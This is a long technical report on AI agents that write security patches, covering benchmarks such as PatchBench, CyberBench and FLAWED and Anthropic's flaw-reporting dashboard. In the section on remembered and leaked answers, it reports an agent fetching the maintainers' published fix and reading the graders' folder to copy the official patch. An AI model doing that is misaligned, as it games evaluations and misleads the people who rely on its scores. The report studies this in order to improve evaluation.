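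An agent can start from a fuzzer's crash or from a written report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz*, when they adapted an agent for ordinary bug reports to security work. A person who writes a report usually explains what went wrong and which parts of the program are involved, but seldom includes a ready-to-run test. The agent then has to write one, and may repair the wrong thing if it misunderstands the report. A fuzzer supplies an input known to trigger the flaw, so the agent can try many patches against it. However, the crash report contains little beyond the type of error and the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program stopped.

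Their agent, CodeRover-S, makes up for this by running the crashing input, recording which functions call which, and looking up the data types used near the suspected fault. These additions raised its success rate by about five percentage points. On 45 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had made public but maintainers had not yet fixed, it produced a patch that stopped the crash for 73.3%. The researchers checked the patches by hand and submitted several, and maintainers had merged five by publication.

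Some agents write patches without reproducing the flaw. Three AIxCC teams did this for flaws that are obvious in the code but hard to trigger. Because the contest penalised bad patches, they submitted only a limited number of these patches, and did so late. This sometimes worked. According to Trail of Bits, three of the first 11 patches for unplanted flaws were written without a crashing input.

### From the crash to its cause

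In the `greet` program from the first section, the sanitizer stops at the `strcpy` line, which is also where the repair belongs. In a large program, the crash can be far from the code that needs repair. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gives an example from Google DeepMind's patching agent, in which the crash report showed a write outside a buffer, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements while reading a file. Adding only a length check at the crash would have left that mistake in place.

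Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, looked at why agents produce such shallow repairs. They took 24 flaws that one agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten runs. In nine cases it never looked at the right place in the code. In another nine it looked there, but other code it had read led it to make its edit elsewhere. In the last six it stayed in the right place but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Giving an agent more code to read would help with the first group but probably make the second worse.

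Their own agent, Kumushi, therefore gathers evidence widely and then narrows it. A fuzzer spends up to 12 hours changing the original input to produce other inputs that still crash the program. These usually reach the same flaw by different routes, so functions that appear in most of the runs are likely places to look for it. Kumushi ranks the candidates and gives the model only the top 20. In automated checks on 178 flaws in C and C++, Kumushi did not differ significantly from Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Experts who compared the patches without knowing their origin preferred Kumushi's for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39, and rated 37 pairs equal. The extra work therefore seems to produce better repairs, but a delay of up to 12 hours is a serious drawback if attackers are already using the flaw.

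*ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a flaw by comparing a run that crashes with a similar one that doesn't. Its agent edits the crashing input until it passes safely through the same code, then records the values of variables in both runs. For a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, the program was safe with 62 arguments but overran its stack with 63. The agent inferred that the program should reserve enough stack space before using it. Rejecting the crashing input would have left the error in place. Across 200 flaws in C and C++, these comparisons raised the share of patches that passed the benchmark's checks by 26.8 percentage points on average. The method needs a harmless input that still reaches the faulty code, which is difficult to find when a small edit makes a file unreadable.

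### One agent or a panel

Even when the agent knows roughly what to change, it needs to see the definitions the change depends on. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in the web server Nginx from the AIxCC semifinal. Only five of the basic agent's 20 attempted patches compiled, because two type definitions were in files the model had not seen. When the team added those definitions, 18 of 20 compiled.

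The AIxCC finalists organized patch writing in different ways. Trail of Bits used separate agents to find the cause, fetch code, write the patch and review failures. Each agent then has less to keep track of, but an early mistake about the cause can mislead the rest. Team Atlanta ran eight agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Shellphish, a university team, collected all the passing patches and ranked them, which takes longer but avoids accepting a poor patch just because it came first.

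Team Atlanta later tested ten combinations of model and agent software on the 63 planted flaws and reviewed the patches by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 (71%), with models from February 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fixed 33 of the same flaws.

The team then had another model choose among patches from several agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Choosing from three patches worked best on average, while adding more cost more and did not reliably help. The model doing the choosing had no extra information, but a patch that only hides the crash may be easier to recognise beside one that removes the cause. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

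In that test, changing the model made more difference than changing the agent software around it, known as the scaffold. Fort, whose tests of small models are described in the previous section, concluded that the scaffold matters more for finding flaws. Liu and colleagues also found that the scaffold had a large effect. Their system's pass rate on the checks was 42 percentage points higher than a rival's when both used the same small model, GPT-5 mini. One explanation is that a scaffold helps most when the model is weak, because a strong model can plan much of the investigation itself. Codex did well against Kumushi in the automated checks, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

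### Compile, test, replay and try again

Rebuilding a large program for every patch attempt is slow. In AIxCC, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and building the network analyser Wireshark took most of that time. As a result, Atlantis failed to patch at least one flaw that one of its agents could patch in the laboratory.

OSS-CRS avoids most of this work by saving a snapshot of the compiled program. For each candidate patch, it restores the snapshot, applies the change and recompiles only the affected parts. It then replays the crashing input and runs the project's regression tests. Compiling first makes sense because a compiler error is usually the fastest way to rule out a patch. The order of the other two checks matters less, since a patch has to pass both.

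Developers also choose how many crashing inputs to replay against a patch. Replaying one is quick, but a patch can block that input while a similar one still crashes the program. Two AIxCC teams kept most of the speed by using a single input while drafting and more before submitting. Several inputs may also share one cause, so four teams worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop all the known crashes, to avoid submitting the same repair twice.

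Allowing several attempts takes little extra effort and is usually worthwhile. Team Atlanta's agents got three attempts per flaw and received the error output after each failure. ContraFix also passes on the rejected patch and the reasoning behind it, so that the next attempt doesn't repeat the same mistake. But retries only help when a check rejects the faulty patch. The faulty `greet` patch that uses `>` would pass the replay, so the loop would end with the flaw still there. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tried single attempts, attempts with feedback from a checker and free exploration on six difficult vulnerabilities, and found a low rate of complete fixes overall.

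Human review of patches costs more than generating them. Zhang and colleagues spent about $341 on models to run their two simple agents three times on each of the 63 flaws, but checking the resulting patches took two person-weeks.

Yan recommends one more test before a person sees the patch. A fresh agent attacks the repaired code, looking for another way to trigger the same failure. A person then approves the change before it enters the project. Yan knows of few companies that have fully automated the review of security patches.

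### CodeMender and the OSS-Fuzz service

CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, combines most of these steps in one product. It originally ran on Google's Gemini Deep Think models. Its tools include a debugger, a code browser, fuzzing, differential testing and solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A critique agent compares the old and new code to look for unintended changes. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, a model acting as a judge flagged an edited function as no longer doing the same job, and CodeMender used that feedback to correct the edit. CodeMender can also rewrite working code to add memory checks, which is closer to translation than to patching.

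In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Google did not say how many patches the researchers or the maintainers rejected, so the 72 fixes show that CodeMender can write acceptable patches but not how often it does.

Companies have been able to try CodeMender on their own code since July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a version that scans code, builds an exploit in the customer's own sandbox to confirm each flaw, and drafts a patch for a developer to approve. The model runs on Google's servers, while a program on the customer's computer compiles the code, runs the tests and sends Google the snippets the model needs. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promise "zero retention of source code data". However, Google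 Cloud's *CodeMender overview* allows Google to keep session data, including snippets, for up to seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner, so a company with secret code would be safer assuming that Google may keep its snippets for that long.

Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz on 29 July 2026. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw, it now passes the crash details and relevant source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. Google then tests the patch in an isolated environment to confirm that it compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. If the patch meets these conditions, the maintainers receive it with the private vulnerability report. The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++, where the sanitizer's signal is clearest.

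Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get the patches automatically, but can opt out by changing a setting. Google also checks each project's contribution rules and doesn't send patches to those that restrict AI-written code. Google engineers review the proposed patches, which Kilian and Ingram call a temporary measure for the test phase. This review spares maintainers some bad patches, but early results will reflect the engineers' judgement as well as the quality of CodeMender's patches.

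Google does not appear to have published any figures since July on how many of these patches maintainers accept. The most useful figures would separate patches that maintainers merged unchanged from those they had to rewrite, and would count the ones that Google's engineers held back. As an older benchmark for speed, a 2021 study cited by Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that projects took a median of 5.3 days to fix a bug reported by OSS-Fuzz, and that 10% were still open after 90 days. Maintainers already fixed most bugs quickly, so the service could help most with the slowest 10%.

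### Flaws that do not crash

The procedure works less well when a flaw causes no crash or an uninformative one. For seven Java flaws in AIxCC, neither the contest systems nor the two simple agents produced a valid patch. Four of the seven were infinite loops, which eventually cause the program to exceed its time limit, but a timeout alone gives the agent little idea of where the mistake is.

Tool makers can create a signal for some other kinds of flaw. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, raises an alarm if an input makes the program load a class with one particular name. No legitimate input should do that, so the alarm shows that an outsider can choose what code the program loads. For some flaws in Go, Python and JavaScript, ContraFix uses failing security tests in place of sanitizer crashes. It passed the checks on 73.8% of 225 flaws in those languages, compared with 92% in C and C++. The two sets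 of flaws differ in more than language, so the lack of sanitizer crashes may not explain the whole gap.

Authorisation flaws are harder because the program runs as written. Yan's example is an online service that returns an order when someone sends its number. Suppose any logged-in customer can fetch any other customer's order this way. The service does not crash, and the reply looks normal. This is a vulnerability only because customers should not see each other's orders, and that rule may not be written anywhere in the code. The rule may also depend on the user's role, since a warehouse worker might need to see every order.

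Yan's remedy is a threat model, a document that lists what needs protecting, how outsiders can reach it and what they might do. A model can draft one from the documentation and past patches, then interview the engineers about what is missing. Once the rule is written down, someone can turn it into a test in which one customer asks for another's order and the service has to refuse. The agent can then check its patch against that test instead of a crash. But a patch can pass the test and still lock out the warehouse workers if nobody mentioned that they need access.

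Google Cloud lists application logic and authentication among the kinds of flaw CodeMender can handle, but gives no success rates for them.

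## Testing whether an AI-written patch is right

The drafting loop stops when a patch compiles, prevents the original crash and passes the project's tests. Many patches that do all three are still wrong. Stronger checks catch more of them but take more work and need things the loop doesn't have, such as a trusted patch to compare with. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest, each with an incorrect patch for the `greet` program that would still pass it.

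| Check | Bad repair of `greet` that passes |
|---|---|
| The program compiles | Adding a comment |
| The supplied input no longer crashes it | Writing `>` for `>=`, which stops the 40-letter name but not a 16-letter one |
| Related crashing inputs do not crash it either | Rejecting every name longer than ten letters |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as a reference fix | Enlarging the buffer to 4,096 bytes, if no test name is that long |
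| An expert agrees | Any mistake the expert also misses |

A reference fix is a repair people already trust, usually the maintainer's own. A harmless input is one that never triggered the flaw. A 12-letter name is a harmless input to `greet`, so testing with one exposes the ten-letter limit.

Most patching benchmarks test a patch by replaying only the one supplied input. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) also used fuzzing to look for further crashes and differential testing to compare behaviour. *P2Patch* (2026) gives an idea of how much a single input misses. After its system writes a patch that blocks the first input, it searches for another input that triggers the same flaw, and it found one in 41% of runs.

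### PatchBench

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, using all the automatic checks. The researchers work at the University of Maryland, and their funders include OpenAI, whose model ranked first.

The benchmark includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions in the stack trace, to exclude those an agent could properly repair by editing near the crash. This makes it harder than a random sample of flaws would be. Each flaw was then moved into a newer version of its project, and the code around it was rewritten so that the historical fix would no longer apply. Every reference fix was also checked by hand, and unrelated changes were removed.

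Two fuzzers each spent ten minutes generating more test inputs. The first started from the supplied input and followed the same path through the program before branching off. It produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from an ordinary fuzzer. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one became the security test. Inputs that crashed neither version were used as harmless inputs. On these, the program with the agent's patch had to run without a sanitizer error and produce the same final output as the reference fix. The patch also had to pass the project's unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

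Each agent received the code, the sanitizer's report and one crashing input. It had no web access and a budget of $5 of model use per flaw. The table shows eight of the 11 agents. OpenHands is open-source agent software. The Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck systems took the top three places in AIxCC.

| Agent | Stops the supplied input | Stops all crashing inputs | Also keeps the program's behaviour |
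|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, the average pass rate falls from 83.1% on the supplied input to 45.3% after every automatic check. Expert review lowers it a little more. Of the Codex patches that passed every automatic check, 7.1% still left part of the cause in place, which would bring Codex's rate down to about 55%.

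The single-input test is also a poor way to rank the agents. GPT-5 stopped the supplied crash far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Without the check that compares outputs, the average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that every one was wrong. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 improved Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and no agent solved any of the 67 hardest flaws at the standard limit.

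Buttercup and RoboDuck were built for this job but did much worse than Codex running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen and colleagues blame features such as a Buttercup component that often failed to find the relevant code. They say Atlantis, which could spend up to $20 per flaw, still follows fixed procedures meant for models that planned poorly. This supports the previous section's suggestion that an elaborate scaffold helps a weak model more than a strong one.

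### A guard in the wrong place

Shen and colleagues give an example of a patch that stops a crash without fixing the mistake that caused it. The example concerns CVE-2022-1276, an old flaw in mruby, the small Ruby implementation from the previous section.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler turns the source code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. When a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler leaves them side by side for the virtual machine to read. When there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and hands over the array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which arrangement to expect.

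The bug occurs when a Ruby program assigns a value to part of a string and also supplies keyword (named) arguments. The keyword arguments and the assigned value take up two extra places, so the compiler should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One part of the compiler used that threshold, but a later condition used 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the total came to 15 and the compiler did not make the array that the virtual machine needed. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as the address of an array and read memory out of bounds.

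The sanitizer's report listed only functions in the virtual machine, because the compiler had already finished. mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead stopped the reported crash by adding a check in the virtual machine that the first argument was an array.

The patch had two defects. First, other virtual machine routines that read arguments lacked the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array could still read out of bounds. Second, if the first argument was an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine treated that array's contents as the whole argument list. The program then kept running with the wrong values, without crashing.

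A second crashing input could expose the first defect, but finding the other requires comparing the program's output with the correct output.

The agent's choice was typical. This flaw comes from SEC-bench, an older set of 300 tasks, where 81% of Codex's patches changed a function in the stack trace. Even for the 92 flaws that developers had repaired outside the stack trace, 64% of its patches changed a function in it. The stack trace is a sensible place to start, but the agent has no reason to look further if the test only replays the crash.

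### Maintainers' tests, and doing without a reference

When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test that records what the program should do. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 old bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust that have such tests. Each agent wrote its patch without seeing the new test, and the researchers then ran the test on the finished patch.

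One of their examples comes from PHP, whose `range()` function makes a list of numbers. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly treated the arguments as text. A cautious patch could reject any call in which either argument is not text. This would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also break `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP allows by design, converting the text to a number. The maintainers' new test checks that call.

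Le and colleagues gave the bugs to three Claude models of increasing strength.

| Model | Stops the supplied input | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests hardly distinguished the models. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash still failed the new test, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.0. The models are getting better at real repairs, but the crash test makes the problem look nearly solved when it isn't. Some failing patches may still be acceptable, since a maintainer's test can be too narrow.

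A company repairing a new flaw has neither a reference fix nor a maintainer's test for it. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one on harmless inputs, which requires neither. But the comparison is misleading when a correct patch should change the output. In the mruby case, the unpatched program already mishandled some calls that did not crash, so the comparison would treat the developers' correction as an error.

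Scanners with fixed rules provide some evidence about a patch because they can flag dangerous code even when nobody has written an attack or found an input that crashes the program. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on Python tasks and used a scanner and a risk score to pick out suspicious code that had passed the ordinary tests. Manual review confirmed 170 security failures in 1,030 runs. In one, the agent checked the length of some user input but still passed it to the operating system as a command. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current agents.

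### Reading 630 patches by hand

Team Atlanta relied on people for the last check. In the previous section's comparison, ten combinations of model and agent software each tried to repair the same 63 planted flaws from AIxCC. The team read all 630 patches, and a further check covered 456 of them. Of the patches that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash, about 20% were still wrong for the best combination and about 40% for the worst.

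The equivalent figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 was about 38%, so the best combination, using models from February 2026, roughly halved the error rate. These errors matter more than patches that fail a test, because the automatic process doesn't detect them.

The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error. Some patches had more than one.

| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value, followed by an early exit that skips later work |
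| Treated the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer in place of a corrected size calculation |
| Used too weak a guard | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge memory requests |
| Relied on the wrong function or type | 15 | A buffer sized from a length that the attacker supplies |
| Chose the wrong defence | 15 | Allowing some protocols in a Log4j lookup feature that should be off entirely |
| Divided the reviewers | 4 | A reasonable patch with some imperfection |

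In PatchBench, the most common error was an incomplete guard near the crash, which accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the supplied input from causing a crash but failed a later check. Shen and colleagues had chosen flaws with distant causes, which probably explains the difference. Some of the patches they describe were drastic. Buttercup, for example, deleted the whole block of code that extracted information from encrypted connections in the network-analysis library nDPI to stop an overflow.

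Comparing patches from different agents can catch some of these errors. In Team Atlanta's selection test, described in the previous section, the chosen patches were right more often than those of any single agent for most group sizes from three to ten, and tied with the best agent at seven and eight. That comparison covers only flaws for which at least one candidate patch was wrong. Three candidates usually worked best. In one trial, eight candidates produced one more correct patch than three, which hardly justifies paying for five more agents. Selection can't help when every candidate is wrong, so a person still has to check the chosen patch.

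### FLAWED

In August 2026, Mierczuk and colleagues reported a much gloomier result from their study of six difficult vulnerabilities, mentioned in the previous section. They called the study FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Their employer, 1Password, sells password managers and used the study to launch a security research group. The company revised its account in October, and the current version is *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

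The six flaws included one in the Linux kernel known as Copy Fail, one in Chrome and one in the mail server Exim. Each fix required changes to several files, functions or code paths. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, said in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they had looked for serious flaws less than two months old so that the models would not reproduce fixes from their training data.

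The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser filters available to vetted security users. They combined three working setups with nine prompts per flaw and ran each combination 20 times, which gave 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in all. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the flaw's cause or repair. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the published fix, leaving 6,080.

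Of the remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% did not fix the flaw, added a new vulnerability, or both.

The 26% figure depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. The share of clean fixes was 31% when they supplied only vetted, correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong. The 31% figure is more relevant to a team that has already diagnosed its flaw. Passing a bug report to an agent without checking it first risks the lower rate, because these models tended to follow confident but mistaken explanations.

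More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit, user input could reach a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input, but the proper repair is to replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page reports the share of robust fixes as 17%.

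An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. At the overall rate of 26%, each clean fix would cost roughly $8 to $11, not including the cost of paying people to identify which patches are clean.

### The dispute over FLAWED

Davi Ottenheimer's flyingpenguin post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) sharply criticises the study. It is a polemic, but its main objections cite figures from the original paper. Claude and ChatGPT graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the graders' only reference fix was the Linux maintainers' first repair. It contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected in their next change.

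As a result, 248 patches repeated the kernel error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that add a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders also marked many Chrome patches as clean when they had only moved the flaw to another part of the code. Both errors made the models look better than they were, though Ottenheimer presents them as reasons to dismiss the study. The graders may also have made mistakes in the other direction, so the 26% could be too high or too low.

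Ottenheimer also points out that the study has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether developers would have done better on the same six flaws. Hussain (2026) adds in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the study contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier work, including AutoPatchBench.

It is less clear how much guidance matters. Ottenheimer quotes a success rate of 65% with correct guidance, while 1Password now gives 31%. The higher figure may include patches that closed the flaw but changed other behaviour. Both figures are well above the 15% for wrong guidance, so correct guidance still seems to help.

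1Password asked the laboratories for comment and published Anthropic's reply, which did not dispute the numbers. Anthropic said that companies can now generate patches faster than they can verify them, that they should verify a patch by running the code rather than by inspecting it, and that domain experts should remain the final reviewers for now. This is good advice, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells the patch generator. PatchBench supports the part about running code, because its tests caught many wrong patches that a quick reading might have accepted. 1Password acknowledged that its default tool settings and cost limits may have held the models back, and that stronger verification might change the outcome.

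### Remembered and leaked answers

Models tested on a public benchmark of old flaws may have seen the fixes in training. Shen and colleagues estimated how often this happens on SEC-bench, where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks. They scored each patch for similarity to the developer's, basing 60% of the score on matching words and symbols and 40% on matching program structure and data flow. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. This threshold produced no false positives in a check against human judgement.

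By this measure, about 25% of the agents' patches were memorised, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent and saw only a short extract of the code. The researchers suspect that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix.

Recall may not explain all of this similarity. A missing length check has only a few sensible repairs, and an agent that can explore the code and run tests is more likely to find the one the developers chose. The human check established that the patches were similar, but that doesn't prove the model remembered anything. On PatchBench, the share of similar patches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. PatchBench moves the flaws and rewrites the code, which should make recall harder, but about 40% of the patches there also changed entirely different places from the reference fix, so they could not resemble it.

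Endor Labs, a security vendor that tests coding agents, now also checks the order of an agent's edits, because an agent may write a memorized fix early and change it later. Comparing only the final patches would miss this.

An agent can also find the answer while it works. Le and colleagues watched Claude Code do so in three ways when they left the opportunity open:

- With web search switched on, which was the default, it fetched the maintainers' fix for a flaw in a Go compression package.
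- In a sanitiser for web pages, the bug report mentioned an earlier issue. The agent searched the project's history for it and found the same change that was needed again.
- In an early version of the researchers' own setup, the agent could open the folder used for grading. It found the official patch for a PHP flaw there and reproduced it.

The second of these is what a good developer would do with a real bug, but it spoils a benchmark because the history contains the answer. Several widely used benchmarks, including SEC-bench, keep the full history. Switching off web search does not solve the problem if the agent can still download files from the command line.

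### Settings, time limits and faulty tests

Missing build instructions can make agents look worse than they are. In experiments by Le and colleagues, telling the agent how to build and test a C or C++ project raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%. The share that passed the maintainers' new test rose only from 28% to 36%. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust projects, which mostly build with standard commands. Two teams could test the same model on the same C flaws and report very different numbers because only one of them gave the agent these instructions.

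Delays can be harder to notice. Claude Code sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check, but the researchers' setup couldn't connect to that model, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. An operator who missed this would have blamed the model for running out of time on large projects, which need many commands.

Time limits affect some agents more than others. In CVE-Bench, described in giovannigatti's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), each of five models had at most 20 turns to repair a flaw in a Python project. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 worked out that the program needed limits on the number and size of message headers, but it added the settings on its last turn and never connected them to the code that reads the headers. With more turns it might have finished. But the extra budget on PatchBench made so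 little difference that a tight limit is unlikely to explain most failures.

A test can reject a correct patch. CVE-Bench covers 20 flaws, and because many of the official fixes came without tests, giovannigatti had Claude Sonnet write them. Each test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the official fix, but five of them rejected other valid repairs. Correcting those five raised every model's score by three to seven percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, but four differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's became statistically significant. The best model, GPT-5.5, still succeeded in only half of its 60 runs.

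Le and colleagues also found correct patches that failed for reasons unrelated to the fix. In one case, the agent had improved the same test file that the maintainers later changed. The grading software could not combine the two versions and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of the cases in a full run. They are easy to avoid by restoring the original test files before adding the new tests.

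The reference fix needs checking as well. A commit listed as the repair of a memory error in the graphics library Skia had only changed the inputs that the fuzzer produced, which stopped the crash without fixing the error. Shen and colleagues reviewed every reference fix because of mistakes like this. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes real security patches that needed a second patch. For example, the first repair for CVE-2018-7191 added a check on device names that contained a new vulnerability.

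Human reviewers are also imperfect judges. LeadDev reports that when the evaluation group METR included known-good human patches in a blind review, maintainers approved only 68% of them. An expert's rejection may therefore reflect a project's standards or the reviewer's taste as much as an error in the code.

Chance can also affect the results, especially in small comparisons such as Team Atlanta's, which didn't repeat its runs because reading the patches took too much effort. giovannigatti estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between models from the same developer would take about 700 tasks, but CVE-Bench has 20.

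The best PatchBench score of 59%, Team Atlanta's 71% and 1Password's 26% can't be compared directly, because the flaws, the models and the strictness of the checks differed. The drop in score within each study is better evidence, since the flaws and the agent stay the same and only the check changes.

### Models released since September

None of the three main studies covers the models released in autumn 2026. Two companies have published results for some of these models, using different tasks.

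*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports on Endor Labs' tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked on code that had once been part of a security fix. They were told only to follow good security practice, not that the code contained a vulnerability. This makes the test harder than ordinary patching and closer to a test of secure programming.

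Fable 5.1 passed the project's ordinary tests on 87.2% of tasks and the hidden security tests on 37.4%. Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%. Of the 156 Fable patches that passed the ordinary tests, 67 (43%) were also secure. Fable completed more tasks than the older Claude Opus 5, but its patches that passed the ordinary tests were no more likely to be secure, since Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Haynes, however, sees a clear step up from about 30% in earlier models.

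Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) is closer to PatchBench. For each of 56 patching tasks, the agent gets a crashing input and a sanitizer report, and the grader compares the patched program with the maintainer's version on hidden inputs. On 5 November, Wonder led with an overall score of 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. These scores also include 60 tasks in which the agent has to find a crash itself, so they don't measure patching alone.

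Refusals also distort the ranking because they count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its normal form and 74.6% with the access Anthropic gives vetted security users. A patch that passes may not fully repair the flaw. For a flaw in OpenSC, three models passed with small local patches, while the maintainers had made a broader change in other files.

The price of a good patch is falling quickly. Haynes reports that each secure patch from Fable 5.1 cost about $10 to generate, compared with about $19 for Opus 5. But someone has to examine all 156 patches that passed the ordinary tests to find the 67 secure ones. Haynes assumes each review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so reviewing them all would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model. The half hour is a guess, and Endor Labs, which sells security tools, has an interest in making the review problem look large.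 Even at five minutes a patch, though, review would cost about twice as much as running the model.

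## Getting fixes reviewed, merged and installed

A correct patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it, the project releases it and they install the new version. Anthropic's dashboard of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software is the most detailed public record of how far such flaws get in this process. It lists a total for each step, from the model flagging a possible flaw to the maintainer patching it, and the totals fall quickly from one step to the next.

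### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
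| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Only 1.7% of the candidates had led to a patch, but this is little evidence about the quality of the rest, because the firms had reviewed just one candidate in six. They confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the candidates still in the queue, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) straight to maintainers, without a firm first reproducing the flaw and writing it up. In some cases the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. The other 1,862 reports went out after a firm's review. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some are duplicates of flaws the projects already knew about, but many are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report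 them.

The share of reports with a patch has doubled since 22 May, when the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6%. Over the next 164 days maintainers patched another 532 flaws, about 23 a week, while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because it was still early in the 90-day disclosure window. By November, the reports sent by 22 May were all more than five months old, so the window no longer explained the delay in patching them. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch. Duplicates among the early reports would lower that figure, and any patches for later reports would raise it.

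Maintainers seem to repair the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 (14%) of about 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, but only about 22 of more than 1,000 less serious ones. Anthropic also said that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow repairs.

### What the dashboard leaves out

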